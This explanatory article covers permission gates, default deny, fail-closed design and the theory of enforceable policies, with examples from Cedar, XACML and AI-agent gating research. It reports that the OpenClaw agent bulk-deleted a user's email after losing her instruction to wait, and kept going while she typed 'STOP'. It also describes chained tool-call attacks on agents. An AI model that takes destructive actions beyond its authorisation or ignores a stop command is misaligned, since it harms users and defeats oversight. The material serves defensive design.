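# Permission gates and fail-closed design for autonomous software

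## What a permission gate is

A permission gate is a component that blocks a program's action, such as making a payment or deleting a file, until an explicit authorisation condition is met. Multi-user operating systems have used such gates for half a century to keep users out of one another's files, and railways and factories have used physical versions for even longer. AI agents have made these gates more important. In an agent, a language model chooses the next step and carries it out through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, command or service. A gate on an agent holds each tool call until some component other than the model has checked it.

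The alternative is to write the rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, did this with OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a Mac mini at home. Yue asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens a long session by replacing older parts with a summary. In Yue's words, which Willison (2026) reposted, "it lost my original instruction". OpenClaw started deleting email in bulk. Yue's screenshot of the conversation, which Willison describes, shows four messages sent between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had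 to run to the computer.

The commands in the screenshot targeted everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. This is a little narrower than the account in Goldman (2026), *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, which reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, attributes the failure to an inbox too large for the guardrail prompts that Yue had used in the trial. The inbox's size did trigger the failure, but it could happen because the rule was text in the same working memory as the emails, and nothing outside the model checked whether a deletion complied with it.

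OpenClaw has a real gate, at least in the version that *Exec approvals* documents as of June 2026. When the agent tries to run a command on the host computer, separate software checks the command against a policy and a list of allowed commands, and can hold it until a person approves it. The settings are stored in a file on the host, so compaction of the conversation does not affect them. Yue's posts do not describe how that machine was set up, so they do not show whether the gate was missing, switched off or too loose. If a gate of this design had been set to prompt on every command, each deletion command should have waited for an answer, regardless of what remained in the model's context.

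### The parts of a gate

A shop might let a software agent refund customers up to a limit. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a rule for this case in *Understanding Cedar policies*, its guide to a language for writing access rules. A variant that AWS uses elsewhere permits a user named "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500.

| Term | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The user or program that makes the request | The account "refund-agent" |
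| Action | The operation that the actor requests | Process a refund |
| Resource | The thing that the action touches | The gateway in front of the refund service |
| Context | Facts about this particular request | The amount and the order number |
| Policy | The written rules on which actor may do what to which resource, and under what conditions | "refund-agent may process refunds under $500" |
| Decision point | The component that evaluates the policy and answers allow or deny | The program that evaluates the Cedar rule |
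| Enforcement point | The place in the execution path that holds an action, then releases or blocks it | The gateway that all refund calls must pass |
| Grant | A recorded permission for a stated scope, time and holder | "refund-agent may go up to $800 until 31 January" |
| Approval | An explicit yes from a person or designated reviewer to a particular action or scope | A supervisor's yes to $750 on one order |

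Now suppose a customer complains about a defective product and the agent settles on a refund of $750. AWS uses a request like this as a test that the gate should fail. It goes through these steps:

1. The agent issues a tool call with the order number, the amount and a reason ("Defective product"). The call arrives at the enforcement point, which holds it. The refund service has received nothing so far.
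2. The enforcement point puts a question to the decision point: may this actor perform this action on this resource, given these facts? The actor's name comes from the account's login credentials, and the agent cannot change it by describing itself differently.
3. The decision point evaluates the rule. The user, the action and the gateway all match, but 750 is not less than 500, so the rule does not apply. No other rule permits the refund, and the answer is deny.
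4. The enforcement point drops the call and returns a refusal to the agent. If the amount had been $200, the answer would have been allow and the call would have gone on to the refund service.

The rule does not check the reason given for a refund, so even a persuasive description of the defect cannot change the result. It also checks each call separately, so two $375 refunds on the same order would both pass. AWS's guide describes the limit as "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500. A gate enforces the policy as written, including any mistakes, so this one would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

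The limit is a safety property, a rule that some bad event never happens. Any violation therefore occurs at a definite moment, in this case when a refund of $500 or more goes out without authorisation.

Many systems put the decision point and the enforcement point in separate programs. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardizes the messages between the two, so that neither program depends on how the other works internally. The OpenID Foundation publishes the standard, which does not prescribe a policy language. With this separation, the shop can change its refund limit in one place without changing the tools that the limit governs. However, the connection between the programs can fail, so the shop has to decide in advance what the enforcement point does when it receives no answer.

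A permission can also become a stale authorisation, meaning that the facts supporting it have changed since someone gave it. Suppose a supervisor approves the $750 refund on Monday, the customer's bank reverses the original payment on Tuesday, and the agent pays the refund on Wednesday. The customer gets the money twice. Somebody who notices in time can prevent this by revocation, which is the withdrawal of a permission before it expires. Revocation is harder in systems that give the actor a capability, an unforgeable token that both names an object and carries the right to use it, much as a theatre ticket admits whoever holds it.

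### Default deny, fail closed and least privilege

These three terms concern separate questions, and a system can get one right and the others wrong. People often use them as if they all meant the same cautious attitude.

A gate with default deny refuses any request that no rule covers. If refund-agent tries to change a customer's delivery address and no policy mentions addresses, the gate blocks the change.

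"Fail closed" describes how a gate behaves during a fault. If the decision point has crashed, a gate that fails closed refuses even a $200 refund that the policy permits, while a gate that fails open allows every request, even a $50,000 refund. Refusing the $200 refund is a spurious refusal because nothing was wrong with the request. Designers who choose to fail closed accept some spurious refusals.

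Least privilege concerns how much power the policy grants. If the shop has never needed to refund more than $120, a limit of $500 gives the agent more power than its job requires, even if the gate enforces that limit reliably.

OpenClaw's settings show how the first two come apart in a real product. One setting, "security", determines which commands may run at all, and its "allowlist" value admits only commands on a list. A second can send anything off the list to a person for approval. A third, "askFallback", determines what happens when approval is necessary and no approval screen is reachable. An owner can choose the allowlist and still set the fallback to "full", which means allow. In normal operation that machine follows default deny, with a person's yes as the only way past the list. Let the approval screen go offline, though, and commands that nobody has listed or approved will run.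 (OpenClaw uses "deny" as the fallback where the owner has set nothing.)

Setting the fallback to "deny" fixes that problem but does not enforce least privilege. An entry on OpenClaw's list that names only a program allows every use of that program. If the entry is the Python interpreter, the agent can run any Python script, which on most computers is enough to delete files or send data out. Even though the machine follows default deny and fails closed, the agent can still do a great deal of damage until the owner narrows the entry to one named script.

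The reverse combination, a gate that fails closed but has no default deny, is easy to build by accident. Suppose the shop's gateway has a list of forbidden calls and stops all traffic whenever the decision point doesn't respond. While the decision point is working, any call that isn't on the list goes through.

### Where the ideas come from

Failing closed is older than computers. Railway engineers in the nineteenth century wired signals so that a current had to flow to hold them at "clear". If a wire broke, the current stopped and the signal showed "stop". The design works because a halted train is normally in a safe state, meaning it can be left that way without causing harm. Factories use a related device called an interlock, which prevents an operation unless a physical condition holds. For example, an interlock can keep a press from closing while its guard is open.

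In computing, permission gates can be traced fairly precisely to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and asked a panel of specialists how to make that safe. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), assumed that the attacker was a legitimate user who could write and run programs on the machine, so a barrier around the computer would not help. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user may do. The list can be drawn as a matrix with actors as rows, resources as columns and permitted operations in the cells.

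The part of the report with the longest afterlife is a set of three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper proof.
- The system must invoke it every time. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

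Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, as a reference monitor might, but programs had to call the operating system for input and output. Most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always happen. If the operating system is counted as the checking mechanism, that mechanism was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

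Yue's instruction to OpenClaw also fails the requirements. It was not tamper proof, because routine housekeeping erased it. No component consulted it before each deletion. A language model stood in for the checking mechanism, and nobody can test a language model completely. OpenClaw's approval software could meet the requirements, though whether a given installation does depends on what else the agent can reach on the same computer.

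Three years after the Air Force report, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the field much of the vocabulary it still uses. Their tutorial lists eight design principles:

- **Economy of mechanism:** keep the design small and simple, because normal use will not reveal an unwanted way in.
- **Fail-safe defaults:** base decisions on permission, with no access as the starting point.
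- **Complete mediation:** check every access to every object. Gate designers use the term for the requirement that every protected action pass through the gate. An action that reaches its effect unchecked is a bypass.
- **Open design:** do not depend on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works.
- **Separation of privilege:** where feasible, require two keys in different hands.
- **Least privilege:** give each program and user only what the job needs.
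- **Least common mechanism:** minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on.
- **Psychological acceptability:** make the mechanism easy enough that people apply it correctly out of habit.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not as absolute rules. The second, "fail-safe defaults", prescribes default deny, but its name sounds like a rule about breakdowns, which has probably caused some of the confusion between default deny and failing closed. The failures Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind were mistakes by designers and programmers. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 and later chaired the Air Force panel.

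They argue for it on the grounds that someone will overlook something in any large system, so it matters how the oversight shows up. Suppose the shop starts using store credit to compensate customers, and nobody updates the gate. If the gate works from a list of permitted calls, the agent's first attempt to issue store credit fails, a customer complains, and someone adds the missing rule. If the gate works from a list of forbidden calls, the agent can issue unlimited store credit. No transaction fails, so the shop may find out only when it does its accounts. In general, a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which is safe and quickly noticed, while a mistake in one that excludes access tends to let actions through, which nobody has a reason to check in normal use.

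This seems right, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that someone who cares about a wrongful refusal will find out about it. That is likely for a daily task, but much less likely for a permission that matters only in an emergency, or when an agent is refused, tries something else and never mentions it. The second is that the mistake is an omission, such as a missing permission. If a shop employee types 5000 instead of 500 as the refund limit, the mistake is in a rule that grants access. The gate will then allow refunds of up to ten times the intended limit, and customers who receive them are unlikely to complain.

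## What a gate can guarantee, and on what conditions

The shop's gate allows two $375 refunds on one order because its rule covers one call at a time. A gate that kept a running total for each order could stop the second refund. But no gate could enforce the rule "every customer with a valid claim gets a refund", because a gate can only block calls. Schneider worked out what separates these two rules in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000).

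Schneider considered any mechanism that observes the steps of a running program and stops the program when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor work this way, and so does the shop's gateway. Such a mechanism has a record of what the program has done and knows what it is about to do. It has no information about what the program will do afterwards, or what it would have done with different inputs. Schneider proved that a mechanism with only this information can enforce safety properties and nothing beyond them. (Schneider's mechanism terminates the program, while the shop's gateway refuses one call and lets the agent carry on. Allowing either response does not change which rules are enforceable.)

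### Three conditions on the rule

A run is the sequence of steps that a program takes, which may be endless. Let S be the set of all runs that a program can produce, P the policy as it applies to S, and p a test that a single run passes or fails. An enforceable policy has to meet three conditions:

1. The rule applies to each run alone. In symbols, P(S) ⇔ ∀σ ∈ S: p(σ). The program complies exactly when every run σ passes the test, without any comparison between runs.
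2. Nothing that happens later can redeem a forbidden beginning. In symbols, ¬p(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬p(τσ), where τ is a finite run and τσ is τ followed by σ. The program might halt right after τ, so the mechanism has to prevent τ even if a later step would have put things right.
3. Every violation shows after finitely many steps. In symbols, ¬p(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬p(σ[..i]), where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ.

A cap of $500 on the total refunded per order meets all three. Whether the agent broke the cap depends only on the history of one run, no later step can undo a violation, and the violation occurs at the specific refund that takes the total above $500.

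Suppose the shop wants every refund to have a matching entry in its accounts, and the agent pays first and records afterwards. This rule fails the second condition, because a run violates it after the payment but complies again once the agent makes the entry. The gate has to decide whether to allow the payment before anyone knows whether the entry will follow. The shop can avoid this problem by reversing the order, so that the gate refuses any refund without an earlier entry. The reversed rule is a safety property, although it permits an entry that no refund follows.

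### A gate with a memory

A gate needs some memory of past steps to enforce a rule about sequences. Schneider describes this memory as a security automaton, which consists of a set of states, one or more starting states, and a transition function that gives the next state or states for each step the program attempts. If the function gives no next state, the gate stops the program.

Schneider's main example is "no Send after FileRead", a rule that might keep a downloaded program from leaking the files it reads. It takes two states, "no file read" and "file read". In the first, a FileRead moves the automaton to the second, and any other step leaves it where it is. In the second, every step except Send leaves the state unchanged, and Send has no transition. Here is the automaton at work on a run of four steps:

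| Step | The program attempts to | State before | State after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send the draft to a server | No file read | No file read | Released |
| 2 | Read the customer file | No file read | File read | Released |
| 3 | Write to the draft | File read | File read | Released |
| 4 | Send the draft to a server | File read | None | Stopped |

A gate that evaluates each call alone must return the same decision at steps 1 and 4, because the calls are identical. If it allows them, the customer file can go out in the draft, and if it denies them, it also blocks the harmless message at step 1. The gate could refuse all file reads instead, but that would block harmless reads too. Rewording a per-call rule cannot solve this, because the rule's owners object only to the combination of calls.

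Attackers exploit this gap by chaining individually harmless calls into a harmful sequence. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) cites the STAC benchmark, which contains 483 such attacks. STAC's developers report success rates above 90%.

Several recent designs for AI agents therefore give the gate a memory:

- *Sapien* (2026) comes closest to Schneider's scheme. Its policies describe allowed sequences of tool calls, and the gate permits a call only if the history plus that call is a valid beginning of some allowed sequence.
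- Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, attach a sensitivity label to each file. In their example an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and issues the same upload command again. The copy changes the report's label, so the gate allows the first upload and denies the second.
- AWS has a language called Dogwood, which adds conditions about past events to Cedar, the language of the shop's refund rule. One rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* requires that an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares came back within the past hour.

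InfoQ (2026) reports that Dogwood's evaluation time can grow with the length of the event log, and that its history conditions are not covered by the automated analysis that can check a set of Cedar policies for mistakes. AWS keeps the event history separately for each session, so a rule that depends on history would not connect a file read in one session with a message sent in the next.

How much a gate must store depends on the rule. It needs only two states to enforce "no Send after FileRead", but to enforce a cap per order it must keep a number for every order. Schneider's automata may have infinitely many states, which no real computer can store, but Schneider did not expect this to matter for the policies people want.

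*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to AI agents and adds an explicit condition on the gate's memory. For any policy that at least one run satisfies, a gate can prevent every violation without ever blocking a compliant run if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is enough to tell whether the run so far is still compliant. The theorem assumes correct answers to questions such as "does this email contain personal data?", but in practice a fallible classifier has to supply them.

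### Rules that no gate can enforce

Information flow is the least obvious case. System owners often want a guarantee that outsiders learn nothing about a secret. This guarantee fails Schneider's first condition because what an output reveals depends on what the program would have output in other runs.

Suppose a program holds a secret bit and publishes another bit chosen at random. There are four possible runs (0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1), and the published bit reveals nothing about the secret. If a gate stops every run in which the two bits differ, the two remaining runs are unchanged, but the published bit now reveals the secret. A test that examines runs one at a time therefore cannot distinguish the leaky system from the safe one. Blocking runs caused this leak, but it can never make a program violate a safety property, so gates with different safety policies can work in series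 and together enforce all of them.

In practice, designers enforce a stricter rule that implies the one they want. "No Send after FileRead" is a crude example. Tether's labels make finer distinctions but are still stricter than necessary. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, even if the written bytes are unrelated. This causes spurious refusals. Sistla and colleagues found that, among the runs Tether could trace completely, it blocked 2.3% of the harmless ones on one benchmark of coding agents and 5.0% on another.

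The reason a gate cannot guarantee service is different. Schneider gives an automaton for a seller who has taken a customer's money. After the payment, the only step it permits is delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing. A rule that the service must eventually arrive is a liveness property, meaning that any finite sequence of steps can be extended into a run that satisfies it. However long the customer has waited, delivery might come next, so the gate can never detect a violation.

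Availability shows how much can turn on the wording of a rule:

- "Nobody waits forever for the printer" is a liveness property, so no gate can enforce it.
- "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, because a violation occurs at the sixty-first second. A gate still can't enforce it. Preventing the violation would mean stopping the clock, and stopping the program doesn't do that.
- "Nobody waits for more than 60 steps of the program" is enforceable. The gate halts the program before it takes one step too many. The person at the printer still gets nothing, but the rule holds.

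The 60-second rule matters most for the theory, because it shows that being a safety property is necessary for enforcement but not sufficient.

### Editing the run, and events that nobody can stop

Schneider's limits apply to mechanisms that can only halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a stronger mechanism, the edit automaton, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). It can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action the program did not take. They required a good enforcer to be sound, meaning that everything it outputs complies with the policy, and transparent, meaning that it does not change the meaning of runs that already comply.

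A monitor with these powers can enforce the accounts rule in its original order, at least if the agent handles refunds one at a time. When the agent issues a refund, the monitor holds it and returns a success message. When the accounts entry arrives, the monitor releases both. If the entry never arrives, the refund never goes out. Databases similarly hold a group of changes until the whole group is complete.

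Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any "infinite renewal property" for which a computer can check finite runs and an empty run complies. In such a property, an endless run is valid exactly when it passes through a valid state infinitely often. These properties include every safety property and some, but not all, liveness properties. For example, they exclude the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program could obey this rule but always open the next file before closing the last. At least one file would then always be open, so the monitor would never have a complete group of actions to release.

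The method also works only if the monitor can pretend that an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. An action that depends on the time may have a different effect if the monitor releases it late, and a monitor cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it does not hold. Ray's gates cannot pretend at all. They must decide on each action before it takes effect, and they cannot retract a payment afterwards, so Ray proves that they enforce strictly less than edit automata do. A gate on an agent's tool calls can use the method for actions whose results nobody needs straight away. For most other actions, Schneider's limit is the realistic one.

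The problem with the clock led to another refinement. In 2012 Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, divided actions into controllable ones, which the gate can prevent, and ones that are only observable, which the gate can register but not prevent. A tick of the clock is only observable. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. The gate cannot prevent failures or ticks, but only a login can break this rule, and the gate can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed.
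- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. After a request and three ticks the rule still holds, since the delivery could come at once. The next tick breaks it, and the gate can't refuse a tick.

Basin and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for a gate to enforce a rule. Every violation must become final at an action the gate controls, a computer must be able to decide whether any run has complied so far, and a run with no actions must comply.

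The first of these is a useful test for real policies. When a customer's bank reverses a payment, the shop's gate may receive notice of the reversal but cannot prevent it. The gate can therefore enforce "no refund after a reversal", but it can enforce "no order ever has both a refund and a reversal" only by refusing legitimate refunds, because the reversal may come second. Changes to staff permissions often work the same way. A gate may be unable to stop an administrator from removing someone's role, but it can block that person's later actions.

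*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), on the European Union's data protection law, combines this distinction with the idea of inserting actions. It records separately whether the enforcer can observe, suppress or cause an event. If the enforcer could make the delivery itself, it could enforce the three-unit deadline.

### The guarantee and its five premises

These results support a guarantee with a definite form. Whatever the program attempts, it will not do what the policy's owners meant to forbid, provided that:

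1. Every relevant action reaches the gate before it takes effect. This is complete mediation, and a single unguarded route to the mail server defeats it.
2. The gate can stop the action that would complete a violation. Deadlines in seconds fail here.
3. The program cannot alter the gate, including its code, its policy and its memory of past events. In the file example, a program that could reset the state to "no file read" could send whatever it liked.
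4. The gate decides on facts that are true at the time of the action. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that a valid credential does not settle whether an action is still authorised, because another agent may have used up the allowance, an earlier attempt may have succeeded, or the owner may have revoked the grant.
5. The policy says what its owners mean. Schneider warns that "Send" has to cover every way of sending a message, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

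The premises concern the gate and its surroundings, not the program's intentions or training, which is the main attraction of using gates with AI agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) states as a theorem that if the component that authorises actions is deterministic, sits outside the language model and checks every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that the component denies.

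The theorem nearly restates its premises, so almost all the difficulty lies in making them true. As long as they hold, being more capable gives an agent no advantage against the gate. But more capable agents are likely to be better at making a premise false, for example by finding a route that the designers missed.

Bhattarai and Vu claim only "authorization security", which they distinguish from safety in general. An agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful email. Their theorem leaves the fifth premise to whoever writes the policy.

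A gate's guarantee can depend on many other components. Sistla and colleagues use a proof assistant to verify properties of Tether's policy engine, but the guarantee for the whole system also relies on the operating system's kernel, the software that traces each command, the layer that isolates file changes, the network proxy, and the code that infers from low-level events what a command did. A fault in any of these could let a forbidden action through even if every proof were correct.

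The fourth premise is also hard to meet, because a gate can use only recorded facts. Kekatos and colleagues took the rule that a risky action needs earlier approval, wrote five versions for different types of action, and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The recordings contain no approvals, so the rules fired on every action of a risky type, including actions in 29.3% of the harmless runs. A simple list of risky words would have given the same verdicts.

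### Comparing what a system allows with what its owners approved

A policy usually passes through several forms on its way to the gate. A user approves it in words, software turns it into structured rules, and other software may issue credentials based on those rules. Zhou and Zhang give a condition for checking that nothing goes missing on the way:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is everything that implements it, such as credentials and enforcement rules. E(M(P)) is the set of effects that this implementation allows. The function α translates those effects into the policy's vocabulary, for instance from a network request into "send this document to this person". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. The condition requires that the approved policy permit every effect the implementation allows.

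In their example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The structured policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a general credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and delivers the summary to Bob. Every component has followed its own rules, but the condition fails because the implementation allows an effect, sending to Bob, that the policy does not permit.

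The condition covers effects that a system makes possible, even if no agent has produced them yet, so a clean record in testing cannot show that it holds. A computer can check it directly in some cases. Zhou and Zhang require that the policy and the descriptions of each tool's effects use a sufficiently simple formal language, that the translation err on the side of including too many effects, and that the agent have no unguarded route to the outside. For rules about order or running totals, the two sets must contain whole histories instead of single effects. The check takes the approved policy as correct, so it cannot reveal that the user should have named Carol.

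### A gate that refuses everything

A gate that refuses every request passes the test for any policy, because the set of effects on the left of the condition is then empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set. Such a gate also satisfies every safety property except the degenerate one that Ligatti and colleagues identify, which even a run with no actions violates. The guarantee therefore doesn't show whether the system is useful.

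Designers can end up with a gate that blocks everything by accident. An imperfect classifier can offer a statistical guarantee if it is calibrated on known violations, with a threshold chosen to let through no more than a set share of them. Ray did this with 23 AI judges, using 35 instructions that broke the rules and 97 that did not. With a 5% limit, the procedure set every judge's threshold so that it blocked everything. This probably reflects the small sample more than the quality of the judges, since about 17 violations are too few for the method to certify a 5% limit at any other threshold. With a 10% limit, one of the better judges let through 1% of the violations but also blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

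Transparency rules out a gate that refuses everything, as long as the policy permits something. But transparency only requires the gate to allow what the policy permits. If the shop's policy permits no refunds, a gate that refuses every refund is both sound and transparent.

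## How the decision is computed: default deny, conflicting rules, errors and missing facts

A useful gate must allow some requests, so the decision point needs a way to tell which. With a single rule, like the shop's $500 refund limit, the method is obvious. Larger policies contain rules that contradict each other, rules that fail to evaluate, and rules that depend on facts missing from the request. Cedar, the language the refund rule is written in, handles all three cases with a short algorithm that its developers have studied unusually closely.

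### Cedar's algorithm

Every Cedar rule either permits or forbids. Its scope says which actors, actions and resources it covers, and it may add conditions that begin with "when" or "unless". Cedar's documentation describes the evaluation, which amounts to these steps:

1. Compare the request with the scope of each rule. If the actor, action or resource does not match, the rule does not apply.
2. If the scope matches, evaluate the conditions in order. The rule applies if every "when" condition is true and every "unless" condition is false. If a condition cannot be evaluated, stop there and record an error for that rule.
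3. If any forbid rule applies, the answer is deny.
4. Otherwise, if any permit rule applies, the answer is allow.
5. Otherwise, the answer is deny.

The last step is default deny, so an engine with no rules refuses every request, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* points out. The engine returns its decision along with diagnostics, which list the rules that determined the decision and any rules that raised errors.

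In the refund example, step 5 refuses the $750 request, and the list of determining rules is empty. Step 4 allows the $200 request.

Suppose the shop finds a fault in its refund service and adds a rule that forbids every use of the refund tool. AWS suggests this pattern for temporarily disabling a tool. The $200 refund still meets the permit rule, but step 3 comes first, so the answer is deny. This time the diagnostics list the forbid rule, so an operator can tell that the request was deliberately prohibited and not just left uncovered by any rule.

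Cedar's designers chose this precedence partly to make policies easier to read. Only a permit rule can grant access, and no permit rule added later can override a forbid rule. An administrator can therefore write "no refunds through this tool" without reading the other 200 rules. The order in which the rules are listed doesn't affect the decision.

### Proofs and tests

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how they wrote a second, much simpler version of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of this model:

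- If any forbid rule applies, the answer is deny.
- If no permit rule applies, the answer is deny.
- If the answer is allow, some permit rule applied.
- Neither the order of the rules nor duplicates among them can change the answer.
- The method for selecting only the rules relevant to a request gives the same answer as using all of them.
- If the validator, a tool that checks rules before use, accepts a rule, evaluating that rule never causes a type error (such as reading an attribute that does not exist).
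- Every function finishes.

The proof about the validator was by far the longest, at 4,686 lines, and took 18 person-days, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*.

These proofs cover the model, but customers run a separate version written in Rust. The developers compare the two using differential random testing, in which a program generates rules, data and requests, feeds them to both versions, and reports any disagreement. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most get through millions of inputs. Purely random inputs were of little use because random rules mostly refer to things that don't exist, so they test only the error handling. One generator therefore starts by inventing a schema, which describes the types of actor, resource and attribute, and then produces data and rules that fit it. AWS does not release a new version of Cedar unless the model, proofs and tests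 are up to date.

Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever. Random testing exposed 21 more bugs. Six of those came from comparing the Rust decision engine with the Lean model, and eight came from testing the code that reads and formats rules, which has no Lean model.

All this is good evidence that Cedar's engine follows its algorithm, but not that the algorithm does what a rule's author expects. The first theorem covers only forbid rules that apply, and a forbid rule that raises an error does not count as applying.

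### A forbid rule that disappears

Cedar ignores any rule that raises an error. This is cautious for a permit rule. If a refund request arrived without an amount, the comparison with 500 would fail, so Cedar would ignore the permit rule and deny the request. Ignoring a forbid rule is risky because Cedar could then allow a request that the rule was meant to block.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post for people who write Cedar rules, gives an example with two rules. The first permits anyone to connect to any endpoint (an address on the company's network). The second forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless a fact called `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The software that builds the requests includes this fact for calls from the administrators' network, but for all other calls it leaves the fact out instead of setting it to false.

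| Request to the administrators' endpoint | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `viaAdminNetwork` is true | Applies | Does not apply | Allow |
| `viaAdminNetwork` is false | Applies | Applies | Deny |
| `viaAdminNetwork` is missing | Applies | Error, so Cedar skips it | Allow |

The software never produces the request in the middle row, so the forbid rule never blocks anyone. Administrators can connect as expected, and the only sign of trouble is an error in the diagnostics, which the application might not read. Default deny does not help because the broad permit rule already covers the request, so the forbid rule in effect fails open.

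Cedar's designers considered denying every request for which any rule raises an error, but rejected this because an application that works well with 100 rules might suddenly refuse everything when someone adds a faulty 101st. They also point out that if the faulty rule is skipped instead, applications can still read the diagnostics and refuse the request.

Cedar's design limits the danger of a sudden shutdown. Matching a scope can never raise an error, so a faulty rule can affect only the requests that its scope covers. Under deny-on-error, the faulty rule in the example would have blocked only connections to the administrators' endpoint. Only a faulty rule with a very broad scope could cause a total shutdown. A middle course is to deny only when the rule with the error is a forbid rule. That would have protected the endpoint without letting an error in one permit rule cancel a permission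 granted by another. An application can do this itself, since the diagnostics identify the faulty rules.

### Repairs

It is better to catch the fault before the rule goes live. If the schema lists `viaAdminNetwork` as optional, the validator rejects the rule. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that the validator tracks which optional attributes a rule has already tested for and doesn't let the rule read any others.

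The validator also finds misspelled attributes, which can otherwise go unnoticed for a long time. One Cloud Please gives the example of a login rule that permits access from the primary site, or from anywhere with a special emergency account, but has a typo in the second condition. When people log in from the primary site, the first condition is true, so Cedar never evaluates the second. The typo causes an error only when someone needs the emergency account. Cedar then ignores the rule and denies that person access.

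The validator's guarantee holds only for requests that fit the schema. If the schema wrongly lists `viaAdminNetwork` as always present, the validator accepts the faulty rule.

The rule's author can also check that the fact exists before reading it, as AWS's refund rule does with the caller's username. The repaired rule forbids the connection unless `viaAdminNetwork` exists and is true. If the fact is missing, the "unless" condition is false, so the rule applies and denies the connection.

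An author could instead forbid the connection when `viaAdminNetwork` exists and is false. This version passes validation and never raises an error, but a caller without the fact still gets in. Validation prevents errors, but the author still has to decide what a missing fact should mean. The simplest solution is for the software that builds requests to always send the fact, as either true or false.

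The application can also refuse an allowed request whenever the diagnostics include an error. This protects against undiscovered faulty rules, but it brings back the shutdown risk that Cedar's designers wanted to avoid.

### XACML's four answers

OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) is an older and more elaborate standard for access rules. Its decision point returns one of four answers: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if no rule covers the request, or Indeterminate if an error prevents a decision. A newer OASIS draft keeps the same four.

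XACML also lets a policy's author choose how to combine the results of several rules. The choice affects both conflicts and errors, as a comparison with Cedar shows:

| Method | A permit rule and a deny rule both apply | A permit rule applies and a deny rule raises an error | No rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
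| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable | The earlier rule decides | Permit if the permit rule comes first, otherwise Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit |

The names can mislead. "Deny-unless-permit" sounds strict, and it does provide default deny, but a single permit rule beats any number of deny rules.

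Deny-overrides comes closest to the middle course described above. While combining results, the decision point marks a faulty rule Indeterminate{D} if it could only have denied, Indeterminate{P} if it could only have permitted, and Indeterminate{DP} if it could have done either. In the endpoint example, the faulty rule gives Indeterminate{D} and the other gives Permit. Since the correct decision could have been either deny or permit, the combined result is Indeterminate{DP}, which the decision point reports as plain Indeterminate. If the faulty rule had been a second permit rule, the result would have been Permit, because the error could not have changed the decision.

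An enforcement point that receives Indeterminate still has to release the action or block it. OASIS defines three kinds of enforcement point:

- A deny-biased one releases the action only if the answer is Permit.
- A permit-biased one blocks the action only if the answer is Deny.
- A base one follows Permit and Deny, but the standard leaves its behaviour undefined for the other two answers.

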